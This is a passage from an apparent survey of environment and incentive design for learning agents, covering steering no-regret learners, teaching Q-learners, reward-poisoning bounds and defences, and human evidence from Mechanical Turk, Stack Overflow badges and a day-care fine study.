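With several alternative actions, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Reddi and Brunskill therefore proposed a simpler method, which finds the required payment for one action at a time, starting with the action that is cheapest for the designer. For ten payments and three alternatives, this reduces the bound on the number of states from the order of a million to the order of ten thousand. They also proved a limit on how much more it can cost than the best plan, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of interactions.

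Simulations with up to 20 interactions compared these plans with two simpler strategies. A strategy that always minimised the expected cost of the current interaction did nearly as well as the best plan over short periods, but much worse over longer ones. A strategy that worked out all the required payments before choosing the cheapest arrangement did badly over short periods because it spent too long learning. With three alternatives and five possible payments, the simplified method did as well as the best plan at every length tested. The simulated agents were honest and their preferences came from the same probabilities the designer used, so these results give little evidence about how a designer with mistaken beliefs would do.

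Reddi and Brunskill also consider preferences that change. They suppose that the required payment can move up or down by a fixed amount at most L times, as a tenant's might with the seasons. An ordinary MDP can still represent the problem without the persistence assumption, but the bound on its number of states grows quickly. With K possible payments, the bound is proportional to K^(2(L+1)). For ten payments, this factor is 100 with no changes, 10,000 with one and 1,000,000 with two.

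Their agent, like the child, is honest because it is myopic. With only one interaction left, honesty is best for any agent. But Reddi and Brunskill proved that this isn't true over longer periods if the designer raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. In the heating example, suppose two months remain and the lower temperature bothers the tenant by only 9. Accepting 10 twice gains the tenant 2, while refusing it and then accepting 30 gains 21. A strategic tenant therefore refuses the first offer whether the discomfort is 9 or 29, and the landlord pays 170 over the two months, compared with 140 if the offer had been 30 from the start.

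Reddi and Brunskill argue that myopia is still a reasonable assumption in many cases, such as when people don't know, or won't admit, how they feel about exercise or healthy food, or when the agent is a baby learning a new behaviour. This is plausible for an agent that couldn't lie convincingly, but less so for a tenant who gets a better offer after every refusal.

### Committing in advance

A designer that can make binding promises has more options. The parents could announce a single bonus and never change it, so the child would gain nothing by refusing an offer he likes. Suppose, as before, that having him home is worth 6 to them, and that home is equally likely to be worth anything between 0.566 and 1 to him. A fixed bonus of one third per step costs them 3 after discounting and works about 77 per cent of the time, so they gain about 2.3 per walk on average. If they instead search for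 a bonus and the child is very patient, he holds out for 0.440, and they gain only about 2.04 per walk once he accepts.

The fixed offer saves money, but in the other 23 per cent of cases the child stays in the park although his parents could have afforded to bring him home. They would then be tempted to raise the offer, and if he expects that, he has a reason to hold out again.

The parents could also keep searching but change the bonus only once every ten walks. A child who refuses the first offer would then give up ten walks of gains, which is worthwhile only if w is above about 0.94, compared with 0.53 before. But an honest child who needs a larger bonus also has to wait. If home is worth 0.6 to him, he comes home after 30 walks in the park instead of three.

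Commitment can also make the designer's calculations easier. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues) studies a designer that influences an agent with information instead of payments, such as an app that advises its user. The designer can efficiently compute the best advice for an agent that considers only its immediate reward. For an agent that looks ahead, even finding approximately the best advice is NP-hard. But if the designer can commit to stop giving advice when the agent disobeys, it can efficiently compute a good strategy. This strategy does as well as the designer could against an agent that plans ahead in its environment but ignores future advice. Zhang and Parkes call that kind of agent myopically rational.

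A designer can sometimes do better by leaving some agents a reason to lie. *Persuading a Credible Agent* (2024) shows this in a setting where the designer again influences the agent through information. The agent first reports its type and then has to act as an agent of that type would, even if the report was false. A linear program can find the best scheme among those that give the agent no reason to lie, but that scheme can be arbitrarily worse for the designer than one that gives some agents a reason to lie. Finding the best scheme overall is NP-hard, even approximately.

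The child in the park is in a similar position, since he can mislead his parents only by acting out the false preference. To pretend that home is worth 0.57 to him, he has to give up the gains from four walks.

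## What if the agent is still learning?

A static agent responds only to its current incentives, so when the parents withdraw their bonus, the child goes back to the park, no matter how long they paid it. A learning agent's behaviour also depends on its past. A bonus changes what the agent tries, and what it learns from this can keep affecting its behaviour after the bonus ends.

Suppose a child chooses each evening between television, which is worth 5 to him, and the piano. His first piano lesson was worth only 1, and he judges each activity by the average of his experiences so far. Further lessons would be worth 6 each, but he would never find this out on his own. His parents can persuade him to take a second lesson with a bonus of just over 4, which raises his average for the piano to 3.5. The next three bonuses only have to exceed 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25. After those lessons his average is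 5, the same as for television, and a token bonus breaks the tie. The bonuses total about 6.4, and from then on he chooses the piano without one.

If further lessons were worth only 3 each, his average would settle near 3, and his parents would have to pay about 2 every evening for as long as they wanted him to play. The first bonus would be the same in both cases, so they can't tell from it whether they will have to pay for a short time or indefinitely.

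Computer scientists study such situations as *principal-agent bandit games*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards the chooser has to discover. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly optimal methods for the designer to learn which incentives to offer. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) considers an agent that is also learning. Like the child, this agent picks the option whose average reward so far, plus the designer's bonus, is highest. The designer sees the agent's choice but not its reward.

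In a second version, the agent sometimes explores, so a refusal may only mean that it was trying another option. The probability that it explores in round t is at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). With a constant of 1, this limit falls to about 3 per cent by round 10,000, so the agent's choices become more reliable evidence over time.

### Looking one step ahead

When several learners affect each other, the designer also has to consider how each one's next learning step will change the others' rewards. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) derives a rule for doing this. Its designer is itself a learning program, which gives rewards and punishments to maximise the learners' total original reward.

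Let θᵢ be the parameters that determine learner i's behaviour, and θₚ those that determine the designer's incentives. Vᵢ is the learner's expected original reward, Bᵢ is its expected reward from incentives, and V is the sum of all the Vᵢ. The symbol ∇ᵢ means the gradient, or direction of steepest increase, with respect to θᵢ. The derivation has four steps.

1. Each learner takes a small step, of size ηᵢ, in the direction that most increases its own reward including incentives: Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ).
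2. The designer can't simply follow the gradient of V in the same way. V depends on how the learners currently behave, and a change in the incentives hasn't affected that yet, so the gradient of V with respect to θₚ is zero.
3. The designer therefore considers V after the learners' next step. For small steps, this is approximately V + Σ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV.
4. In this expression, only the Bᵢ inside Δθᵢ depends on θₚ. Taking the gradient gives the designer's own step:

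Δθₚ = ηₚ · Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢBᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

Each term in the sum multiplies how much a change in the incentives would alter learner i's next step by how much that step would alter the total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on several agents, for example, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so the total rises by 2. Suppose the designer can set only a bonus b for cooperating, and each learner cooperates with probability p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so each learner contributes ηᵢ × 2 × [p(1 − p)]² to the sum. These contributions are positive, so the designer raises the bonus. Once b exceeds 1, the learners start to cooperate more.

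Timing matters because the slope is about 0.19 when a learner cooperates 25 per cent of the time, but only 0.01 when it cooperates 1 per cent of the time. With the same constant bonus, a learner that starts at 1 per cent needs about 22 times as many steps to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 25 per cent. A static agent would switch as soon as the bonus exceeded 1, whatever it had done before.

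### What happens when the incentives stop?

Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of simple learners in three games. Each learner initially cooperated with probability 0.25. Each pair played 4,000 episodes with the designer active, then 4,000 without it. The table gives the probability that both learners cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Gain from defecting if the other cooperates | Gain from defecting if the other defects | No designer | After 4,000 episodes with the designer | After 4,000 more without it |
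|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 0.5 | −1 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The learners in the stag hunt started below the 50 per cent threshold above which cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting. Without incentives, they would have moved towards defection. The incentives raised them above the threshold, and after that their own rewards kept them cooperating.

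In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a higher reward, so cooperation collapsed once the incentives stopped. In Chicken, as in the earlier example of two drivers heading towards each other, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but loses by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so the 53.8 per cent may have been recorded while cooperation was still declining. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

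Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the amount the designer handed out per round fell over time and approached zero. The designer began by rewarding cooperation, which was rare. Once cooperation became common, it could hand out less by punishing the few defections instead. It still had to remain ready to act. Policy teaching's ban on punishments would have ruled out this approach.

The results were weaker when the designer had less information or less freedom. In the main tests, the designer used the learners' exact value functions. When it had to estimate these from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52 per cent in chicken, though it stayed at 96 per cent in the stag hunt. The incentives were also about four to eleven times as large as in the main tests.

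In another variant, the designer could only move rewards from one player to the other. The restriction hardly mattered in chicken, but in the stag hunt average cooperation fell to 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45 points. That would fit about seven runs succeeding and three failing completely. Redistribution can't make mutual defection less attractive to both players at once, which is what the stag hunt requires.

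### Steering learners with shrinking payments

The look-ahead rule requires a model of how the agents learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Brian Hu Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) make a much weaker assumption, that the agents are *no-regret learners*. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always using the single best strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner may use any method whose average regret per round approaches zero. For many standard methods, total regret after T rounds is roughly proportional to √T, so the average shrinks like 1/√T.

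The designer knows the game and wants the players to reach a particular equilibrium. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it makes the following payments to each player in each round:

- nothing, if the player departs from the target;
- a small bonus α, if everyone plays the target;
- 1 + α, if the player does its part but somebody else doesn't.

The payment of 1 is the kind of promise used in k-implementation. It makes the target action at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do, and the bonus α makes it strictly better. Without the bonus, no-regret learners could keep choosing an equally good alternative.

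The average payment can shrink to zero as T grows because a player loses at least α each time it departs from the target. If a player departs in a fraction δ of the rounds, its regret is at least αδT. With regret of at most √T, δ can't exceed 1/(α√T). In a two-player game, the average payment to each player is then at most α + 1/(α√T), where the second term covers the rounds in which the other player departs. A smaller α reduces the regular bonus but allows more departures. The bound is smallest when α = T^(−1/4).

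| Rounds | α | Departures, at most | Average payment per player, at most | Total per player, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

So the average falls while the total keeps growing. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that a fixed total budget isn't always enough. Consider two players who can coordinate on either A or B, and a designer who wants B but has only 10 to spend. After the first 100 rounds, the players choose A whenever it is still an equilibrium under the designer's payments. Otherwise, they choose a combination of actions for which the designer pays them more than 0.5 in total. The designer can afford at most 20 such rounds, and the players choose A in all the others. Their regret stays within the permitted limit, which grows with √T.

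This seems to conflict with the stag hunt experiment, where cooperation continued without further payments. The results differ because Baumann and colleagues' learners adjusted their behaviour gradually, so they kept cooperating after the incentives ended. The no-regret condition also allows players that return to their old convention as soon as they can. The impossibility result therefore shows that a designer that knows only that the agents have no regret can't rely on a temporary incentive.

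Steering is slower when a game has several moves and the designer sees only the moves that players make. In poker, for example, the designer doesn't see what a player would have done with a different card. For any fixed limit on individual payments, there is a game in which steering fails. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, steering is possible, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8). Halving that bound takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times for T^(−1/4).

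These are worst-case guarantees. In most of the paper's experiments, which used a standard learning method for such games, payments of at most 8 brought the players to the exact target in a finite number of rounds. If the target requires players to randomise, payments alone may not be enough, and the designer also has to send the players private recommendations.

### When the designer doesn't know what the learners want

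When the parents searched for the right bonus, they treated each walk as a response to the current offer. That doesn't work with a no-regret learner, because its behaviour also reflects earlier payments. If a learner has earned 200 more than it would have by repeating any single action, it can do anything for about 200 rounds without breaking the no-regret condition. An observer can't infer anything about its preferences from its refusals during that time.

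*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that avoids this problem. The designer starts by paying the same amount for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent has just taken and raises the others, keeping the average payment the same. If one action is still more attractive than the rest, a no-regret agent can't ignore it forever, so the payment for that action keeps falling. On average, the payments approach the point where all actions are equally good for the agent.

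Suppose action A is worth 0.8 to the agent and action B is worth 0.2. If the average payment is 1, the payments approach 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, so that each action gives the agent 1.5 in total. The difference between the payments, 0.6, equals the difference between the agent's utilities, and the designer needs to know only that difference. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

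With several agents, the designer learns about one at a time. While it learns about one, it signals to the others which actions to take and pays them well for obeying. Afterwards it computes the best arrangement and steers the agents towards it. The designer's average value, after payments, falls short of the best it could guarantee by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4).

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extended this to games with several moves in which the designer sees only what actually happens. Its method learns the players' preferences, computes a good equilibrium and steers towards it in a single process, which Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left as an open problem. The gap to the best equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), and the average payment to T^(−1/8).

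Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each player learns separately in each "context" the designer announces, starting afresh when a new one is announced. This assumption removes much of the difficulty caused by earlier payments, but it is more natural for software than for people, who would probably remember the last context.

Payments are important to these results. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proved that a designer who can influence a learner only through the designer's own moves in the game can't, in general, discover the learner's preferences without more information, such as details of its learning method.

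In two other papers from 2026, the designer switches between incentives that test the agents and incentives based on what the designer has learned so far. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the designer's total loss after t rounds grows no faster than t^γ log t, where γ is at least 2/3 but less than 1, so its average loss approaches zero. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) applies a similar approach to games with many agents and shows that, under a condition on the agents' payoffs, the designer needs only incentives that change at a constant rate with each agent's own action.

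### When the designer doesn't know how the agents learn

A designer may know what the agents want but not how quickly they adapt. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. They argue that this model can describe people better than the no-regret assumption, because people weigh recent experience heavily, while no-regret methods typically have to process the whole history.

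The designer has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and can simulate all of them. But it gets only one attempt with the real agents and can't reset them. It therefore looks for a strategy that adapts to what the agents have done so far. The strategy maximises the following quantity, averaged over the rules on the list:

β × (how good the final behaviour is) − (total payments).

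A larger β makes the designer more willing to pay for a good result.

In one test, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps, with an average learning rate of either 0.7 or 1.0. An attempt succeeded if the agents' final total reward was within 0.01 of the maximum.

| Designer's strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
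| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs as it goes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the agents learn slowly pays about 46 per cent too much. One who wrongly assumes that they learn quickly usually fails, because the payments become too small before the agents have changed. The adaptive strategy largely avoided both problems, although it still failed with 13 per cent of the slow learners.

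When there are many possible learning rules, tracking the probability of each one becomes impractical. For this case, Huang and colleagues split the process into two stages. The designer first chooses incentives that help identify the learning rule, then steers as if its best guess were correct. They tested this on ten agents of three possible types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Two of the types slowed their learning when payments rose above a threshold, to collect more in total. Small payments couldn't reveal this because all three types behaved the same way below the threshold. A designer that chose its tests carefully identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random testing took more than 300.

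Huang and colleagues also proved that steering is possible for a common family of learning rules. The designer can bring the agents as close as it likes to the target if they start with some chance of taking every action, the time available is long enough, and the permitted rewards are large enough. If the designer doesn't know the learning rule, it must also be able to identify it early enough. Both results assume that the true rule is on the designer's list of possible rules, which is hard to guarantee when the agents are people.

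### Teaching a Q-learner

Other work asks how quickly a teacher can produce a chosen policy when it knows exactly how the agent learns. Xuezhou Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, answered this for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the standard version updates one entry:

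new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · old Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · highest Q value in s′).

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with some probability it explores. The teacher can see these estimates and give a reward of any size, positive or negative, so it can move the action just taken to the top or bottom of the agent's ranking with a single reward.

Suppose the child ranks television first, drawing second and the piano last, and the teacher wants him to choose the piano. If he never explores, the teacher has to wait until he watches television and punish that, then wait until he draws and punish that too. With A actions, this takes up to A − 1 visits to the state. A teacher who could also choose the child's action could make him play the piano and reward him for it, which would take only one visit.

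The harder part is getting the agent to the states where it still has something to learn. Suppose a state is ten steps away, the agent makes an exploratory move 10 per cent of the time, and any such move ruins the attempt. Reaching the state then takes about 2.9 attempts on average, or about 194 if it is 50 steps away. These figures assume that the teacher can choose which of an action's possible outcomes occurs. Policy teaching is closer to the case where chance decides. If each correct move then works only half the time, reaching the state ten steps away takes about 2,900 attempts.

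NavTeach, a method from Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, uses temporary rewards to deal with this. To teach the child what to do on a distant square, the teacher first rewards him for walking there. Once he has learned the right action on that square, the teacher changes the rewards along the route to lead him to the next square. NavTeach orders the squares so that later routes never pass through squares where he has already learned the final policy. The child may spend much of his training following routes he won't use afterwards.

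The teacher can choose a target policy that isn't optimal under the environment's own rewards, because training ends as soon as the agent has learned it. If the agent kept learning from the original rewards, it could unlearn the policy, as agents unlearned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The result therefore measures how quickly rewards can teach a policy, but not what is needed to maintain it.

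### Changing the environment as the agent learns

A designer can also adjust the transitions while the agent learns. *Learning to Design Games* (Haifeng Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the environment its own objective, which may depend on anything the agent does. For example, a game designer might want a fair contest or a level that suits the player's skill. The designer looks for the environment that scores best on this objective once the agent has learned to do as well as it can there.

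They concentrate on environments that make the agent's task as hard as possible, to expose its weaknesses. In their main example, the agent looks for the shortest way through a maze while the designer tries to make its path longer. The two take turns, with the designer changing the environment slightly and the agent then training until its policy is optimal again.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues search for a good change by treating the environment as an agent in its own MDP. Its state is the original agent's current state and action, and its action is the original agent's next state. The transition probabilities are then the environment's policy, so the designer can improve them with the usual methods for training agents.

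At each step, the designer treats the agent's policy as fixed, whereas the rule of Baumann and colleagues depends on anticipating how the learners will change. This works here because the designer wants to minimise the same reward that the agent maximises, and a small adjustment to an already optimal policy has almost no effect on that reward. If the designer had a different objective, the agent's adjustment could affect it as much as the designer's own change.

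Walls need a different method because each wall is either present or absent. A generator proposes whole mazes, an agent trains in each one, and the agent's results guide the generator's next proposals. In the experiments, this produced varied and difficult mazes that exploited the weaknesses of different kinds of agent. However, the method requires training an agent for every maze, which is practical when the agent is a small program but not when it is a person learning to find their way around a building.

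### Reward poisoning

An attacker who tampers with a learner's rewards solves the same optimisation problem as a teacher. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* describes forcing a learner to adopt an attacker's policy as "mathematically similar to teaching". The formulas don't depend on whether the target policy is good for the learner, so limits on what a teacher can achieve also apply to an attacker.

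One such limit follows from the bound used in the hypercube argument, that changing each reward by at most c changes a policy's value by at most c/(1 − γ). An attacker limited to such changes therefore can't make a policy optimal if its value is more than 2c/(1 − γ) below the best policy's. In the three-state example, the child prefers the park to home by 3.6. Rewards begin one step after the start, so tampering can close a gap of at most 18c. If c is below 0.2, the park remains his best choice, however long the tampering lasts.

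This suggests defending the agent by limiting how far anyone can alter a single reward and by leaving a large gap between the intended policy and harmful alternatives. Rejecting rewards outside the normal range is a weaker protection. It would stop the enormous rewards that the Q-learning teacher may use, but an attacker could still lower the park's reward from 1 to 0.5, which is within that range. Detecting this change requires measuring the reward independently.

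Watching only the average amount of tampering isn't enough either. An attacker who punishes the right behaviour would tamper less and less as the learner abandons it, just as the designer in the prisoner's dilemma had fewer and fewer defections to punish. A defender should therefore check the rewards for actions the learner now rarely takes, as well as for its usual ones.

Stopping the attack may not undo its effects. If an attacker pushed two cooperating stag hunters well below the 50 per cent threshold, they would keep defecting even after their original rewards were restored. Their operator would have to steer them back above the threshold or restore a copy saved before the attack.

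## How well do the models fit people?

The first examples of environment design involved children, students and website users, but nearly all the agents in the experiments described so far were computer programs. Researchers have since tried some of the ideas on people, mostly online workers and the users of one large website. In these studies, incentives usually changed people's behaviour in the intended direction. The details of the models fit people less well, starting with the assumption that the agent plans optimally.

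### People who don't look far enough ahead

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) study agents that plan with a systematic error. They describe each error by a function d(t), the weight the agent gives to a reward t steps away. For the standard agent, d(t) = γᵗ. They consider two main alternatives:

- A *short-sighted* agent uses γᵗ for rewards up to τ steps away and ignores everything later.
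- A *present-biased* agent uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. This weight drops steeply at first and then levels off.

Yu and Ho illustrate present bias with money. Most people prefer 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days, but many prefer 10 dollars now to 11 tomorrow. With k = 1, the 11 and 10 dollars are worth about 0.108 and 0.099 in the distant case but 5.5 and 10 in the near one, so the preference reverses. No constant discount factor γ can produce both choices, because each extra day of waiting always multiplies the value by γ. A present-biased agent also mispredicts its own choice. It plans to wait for the 11 dollars but takes the 10 on day 100.

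A designer who ignores such errors can fail completely. On the four-by-four grid, home is four steps from the park, so a child in the park who looks only three steps ahead gives no weight to a bonus at home, however large. His parents would conclude from his refusal that he loves the park. A bonus of just over 0.7 for every step towards home would work, because the next few bonuses are always within the three steps he considers. Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes a standard agent may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of what the right model would have achieved.

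Yu and Ho's designer can change the agent's rewards in advance, up or down, at a cost equal to the total size of the changes. Alternatively, it can wait until the agent is about to act and offer a payment for a particular action, which they call an *action nudge*. Finding the best use of either method is generally NP-hard. For changes made in advance, they model the agent as choosing partly at random, as Rabinovich and colleagues did, so that the designer can improve the rewards in small steps.

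Action nudges are easier to plan because the agent doesn't expect them, so they don't affect its view of the future. The designer can therefore work out beforehand the payment needed to induce each action, which is the value the agent sees in its favourite action minus the value it sees in the one the designer wants. If the budget only has to hold on average, a linear program can choose the payments. This avoids the difficulty in the knapsack example, because the designer can pay for an item two times out of three, which averages two thirds of an item.

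Yu and Ho tested both tools on 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker played six navigation games on a ten-by-ten grid and earned a bonus that depended on the rewards they collected. To make the workers short-sighted, the games showed them only the rewards within one, two or three squares. The designer shared the workers' aim of collecting as much reward as possible, and its budget was large enough to induce the best route if the model was right.

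| Treatment | Designer's average gain, in points | Cost, in points | Moves that fit the short-sighted model | Moves that fit the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 53.8% | 33.2% |
| Rewards changed in advance | 142.9 | 73.7 | 54.2% | 36.9% |
| Action nudges | 119.2 | 50.3 | 68.7% | 45.9% |

Each tool produced a net gain of about 69 points. A designer who assumed the workers planned optimally would have changed nothing, since an optimal planner with the same aim as the designer needs no help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that designers do better when they allow for a known limitation. It isn't evidence that people are naturally short-sighted, because the workers couldn't see the distant rewards. It also doesn't show that a designer can lead people away from what they want, although Yu and Ho found this was possible in simulations with a larger budget.

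Low match rates are a problem for a designer who has to learn preferences from behaviour. Even the better model failed to predict nearly half of the moves in the unmodified games. If each move independently has a 54 per cent chance of matching the model, four consecutive moves will all match only about 8 per cent of the time. A designer using active indirect elicitation with such people would soon discard the true reward function. Workers followed the model more closely when nudged, which Yu and Ho think is because a nudge comes with a message that draws attention to the suggested move.

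### Predicting behaviour without a theory of the agent

When Zhang, Parkes and Chen studied human workers, they modelled the workers' output instead of trying to infer what the workers wanted. In *Toward Automatic Task Design* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2010), they and two colleagues asked how to divide an image-labelling job into tasks on Mechanical Turk. They posted a range of designs, fitted simple formulas to the output, and used the formulas to choose better designs.

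Workers had to give a set number of labels for each image in a task. The researchers varied the pay per task (1 to 10 cents), the number of images (1 to 10), the number of labels per image (1 to 10) and the number of tasks. Five workers did each task. The researchers measured output both as the number of distinct labels and as the number of those that also appeared in an existing collection from an online game in which players label images.

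The researchers first posted one design 24 times to see how much the results varied. The number of distinct labels was steady, with a standard deviation of 7 per cent of the average, but the time to finish ranged from 52 minutes to more than eight and a half hours. Some of this variation depended on the time of day, with jobs going fastest when people in India, who did most of the work, were awake.

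They then ran 38 experiments with different designs and found that two formulas fitted the output well. Each explained about 96 per cent of the variation:

distinct labels per worker and task ≈ 0.84 × images × labels requested per image,

matching labels per worker and task ≈ 0.72 × images × ln(labels requested per image + 1).

Because the second formula uses a logarithm, extra labels for the same image bring diminishing returns. Three labels for one image yield about 1.0 matching labels, while one label for each of three images yields about 1.5. Neither formula includes pay. The time to finish was harder to predict. Even a formula with both the pay rate and the time of day explained only 79 per cent of the variation.

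Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran several designs, spending about 5 dollars on each run, and compared those with the same pay per label. The baseline designs put one image in each task.

| Pay per label | Measure of output | Baseline task | Optimised task | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ cent | All distinct labels | 1 image, 3 labels | 9 images, 2 labels each | 38% |
| ⅓ cent | Matching labels | 1 image, 3 labels | 9 images, 1 label each | 71% |
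| 1 cent | All distinct labels | 1 image, 4 labels | 10 images, 1 label each | 33% |
| 1 cent | Matching labels | 1 image, 4 labels | 10 images, 1 label each | 60% |

Some of the improvement came from lower fees rather than from influencing the workers. Amazon charged at least half a cent for every completed task, so larger tasks saved on fees. In the first row, the savings paid for 36 per cent more labels, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. In the third row, they paid for only 2 per cent more, so most of the gain came from asking for one label per image. The formula for distinct labels hadn't predicted this, and the optimised designs exceeded its predictions by 28 and 38 per cent. The formula for matching labels was accurate to within 11 per cent for every design.

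The researchers ran each design only five times, and posted the baseline and optimised designs about a month apart. Still, output had varied little between postings, so the gains are probably real. The approach suits a designer who can run dozens of cheap experiments on a stream of different workers, but not a parent with one child. Formulas fitted to one kind of labelling task would also be little help in predicting how people work on another.

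### Badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, gives users badges for reaching certain totals. For example, the Electorate badge requires 600 votes on questions, and the Civic Duty badge requires 300 votes of any kind. Badges are incentives with a threshold, since users receive nothing until they reach the required total.

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, model each user as solving an MDP whose state, a, is the number of actions of each type taken so far. The user has a preferred mix of actions, p, such as 10 per cent answers and 5 per cent votes, with the rest of life counted as one more type of action. At each step, the user may choose a different mix, x, at a cost that grows with the distance from p. The value of state a is

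U(a) = (value of the badges already earned) + θ · Σ xᵢ · U(a with one more action of type i) − ‖x − p‖²,

where θ is the probability that the user stays on the site for another step. If θ is 0.99, a badge 100 steps away counts for only 37 per cent of its value, while one ten steps away counts for 90 per cent. The user therefore changes behaviour more and more as the badge approaches, then returns to p after earning it.

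Records from Stack Overflow's first two and a half years fit this pattern. Anderson and colleagues aligned the records of users who earned each badge by the day they earned it. The type of voting that the badge rewarded rose in the weeks before that day and fell almost immediately afterwards to near its old level. Most other activity stayed about the same, so users were doing more in total. For the Electorate badge, votes on answers fell as users neared the badge, which suggests that they shifted some effort from those votes to the type the badge rewarded.

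This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody randomly chose who could earn a badge. *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) points out that users change over time for many reasons, and that there are no data on how the same people would have behaved without the badge.

Aligning users' activity by the day they earned a badge can also mislead. Suppose a user ignores badges and casts 2 votes on half the days and 10 on the rest, for an average of 6. The vote that reaches the threshold is five times as likely to fall on a busy day as on a quiet one, so the average for that day is about 8.7. If busy days come in runs, the days around it will tend to be busy too. In *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) fitted a new statistical model to data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and concluded that badges steer fewer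 people than earlier work had suggested. They use "phantom steering" for a pattern that can make users who don't respond to a badge look as if they do. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) likewise found that the effect depends on the type of user.

If users had earned the badge through a chance run of busy days, their activity should have fallen as gradually afterwards as it rose beforehand. The sudden drop therefore suggests that at least some users were working towards the badge, but an average over everyone who earned it can't show how many. A designer who treated the average user as typical would overestimate how strongly most people respond and underestimate the response of a few.

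Anderson and colleagues also used their model to decide how many actions a badge should require. In one case, a user who would otherwise take only about 5 actions responds most to a badge that requires 75. An easier badge stops motivating the user once they earn it, and a much harder one is too far off to matter. Two badges for the same action work best when they are equally valuable and roughly evenly spaced. These results come from the model, and nobody has tested them by changing the badge thresholds on the real site.

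The badges rewarded users for the number of votes they cast, regardless of how carefully they voted. Users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than afterwards. Anderson and colleagues don't establish why, but one possibility is that people in a hurry to vote are less critical. Votes are useful to the website because they help readers find good answers, but counting votes doesn't measure how much they help.

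### When a payment changes the motive

Policy teaching assumes that the agent's own rewards stay the same whatever the designer adds. The best-known evidence against this comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed at that level when they dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

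No fixed reward function can explain why a parent would be punctual without a fine but late with one. A parent who is punctual without a fine must prefer being punctual, and a fine for lateness can only strengthen that preference. Active indirect elicitation would therefore run out of possible explanations and stop.

A simple example shows what may have happened. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 5 to a parent, but guilt about keeping a teacher waiting subtracts 6. Being late is then worth −1, so the parent comes on time. If a fine of 2 adds to the guilt, being late is worth −3 and the parent is even less likely to do it. But if the parent sees the fine as the price of a service, the guilt disappears and being late is worth 3. If the guilt doesn't come back when the fine ends, being late is worth 5.

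Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that the fine changed parents' beliefs rather than their preferences. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and may have feared serious consequences. The small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. If this is right, a much larger fine should work, but if the fine instead removed parents' guilt, the centre might do better never to mention money.

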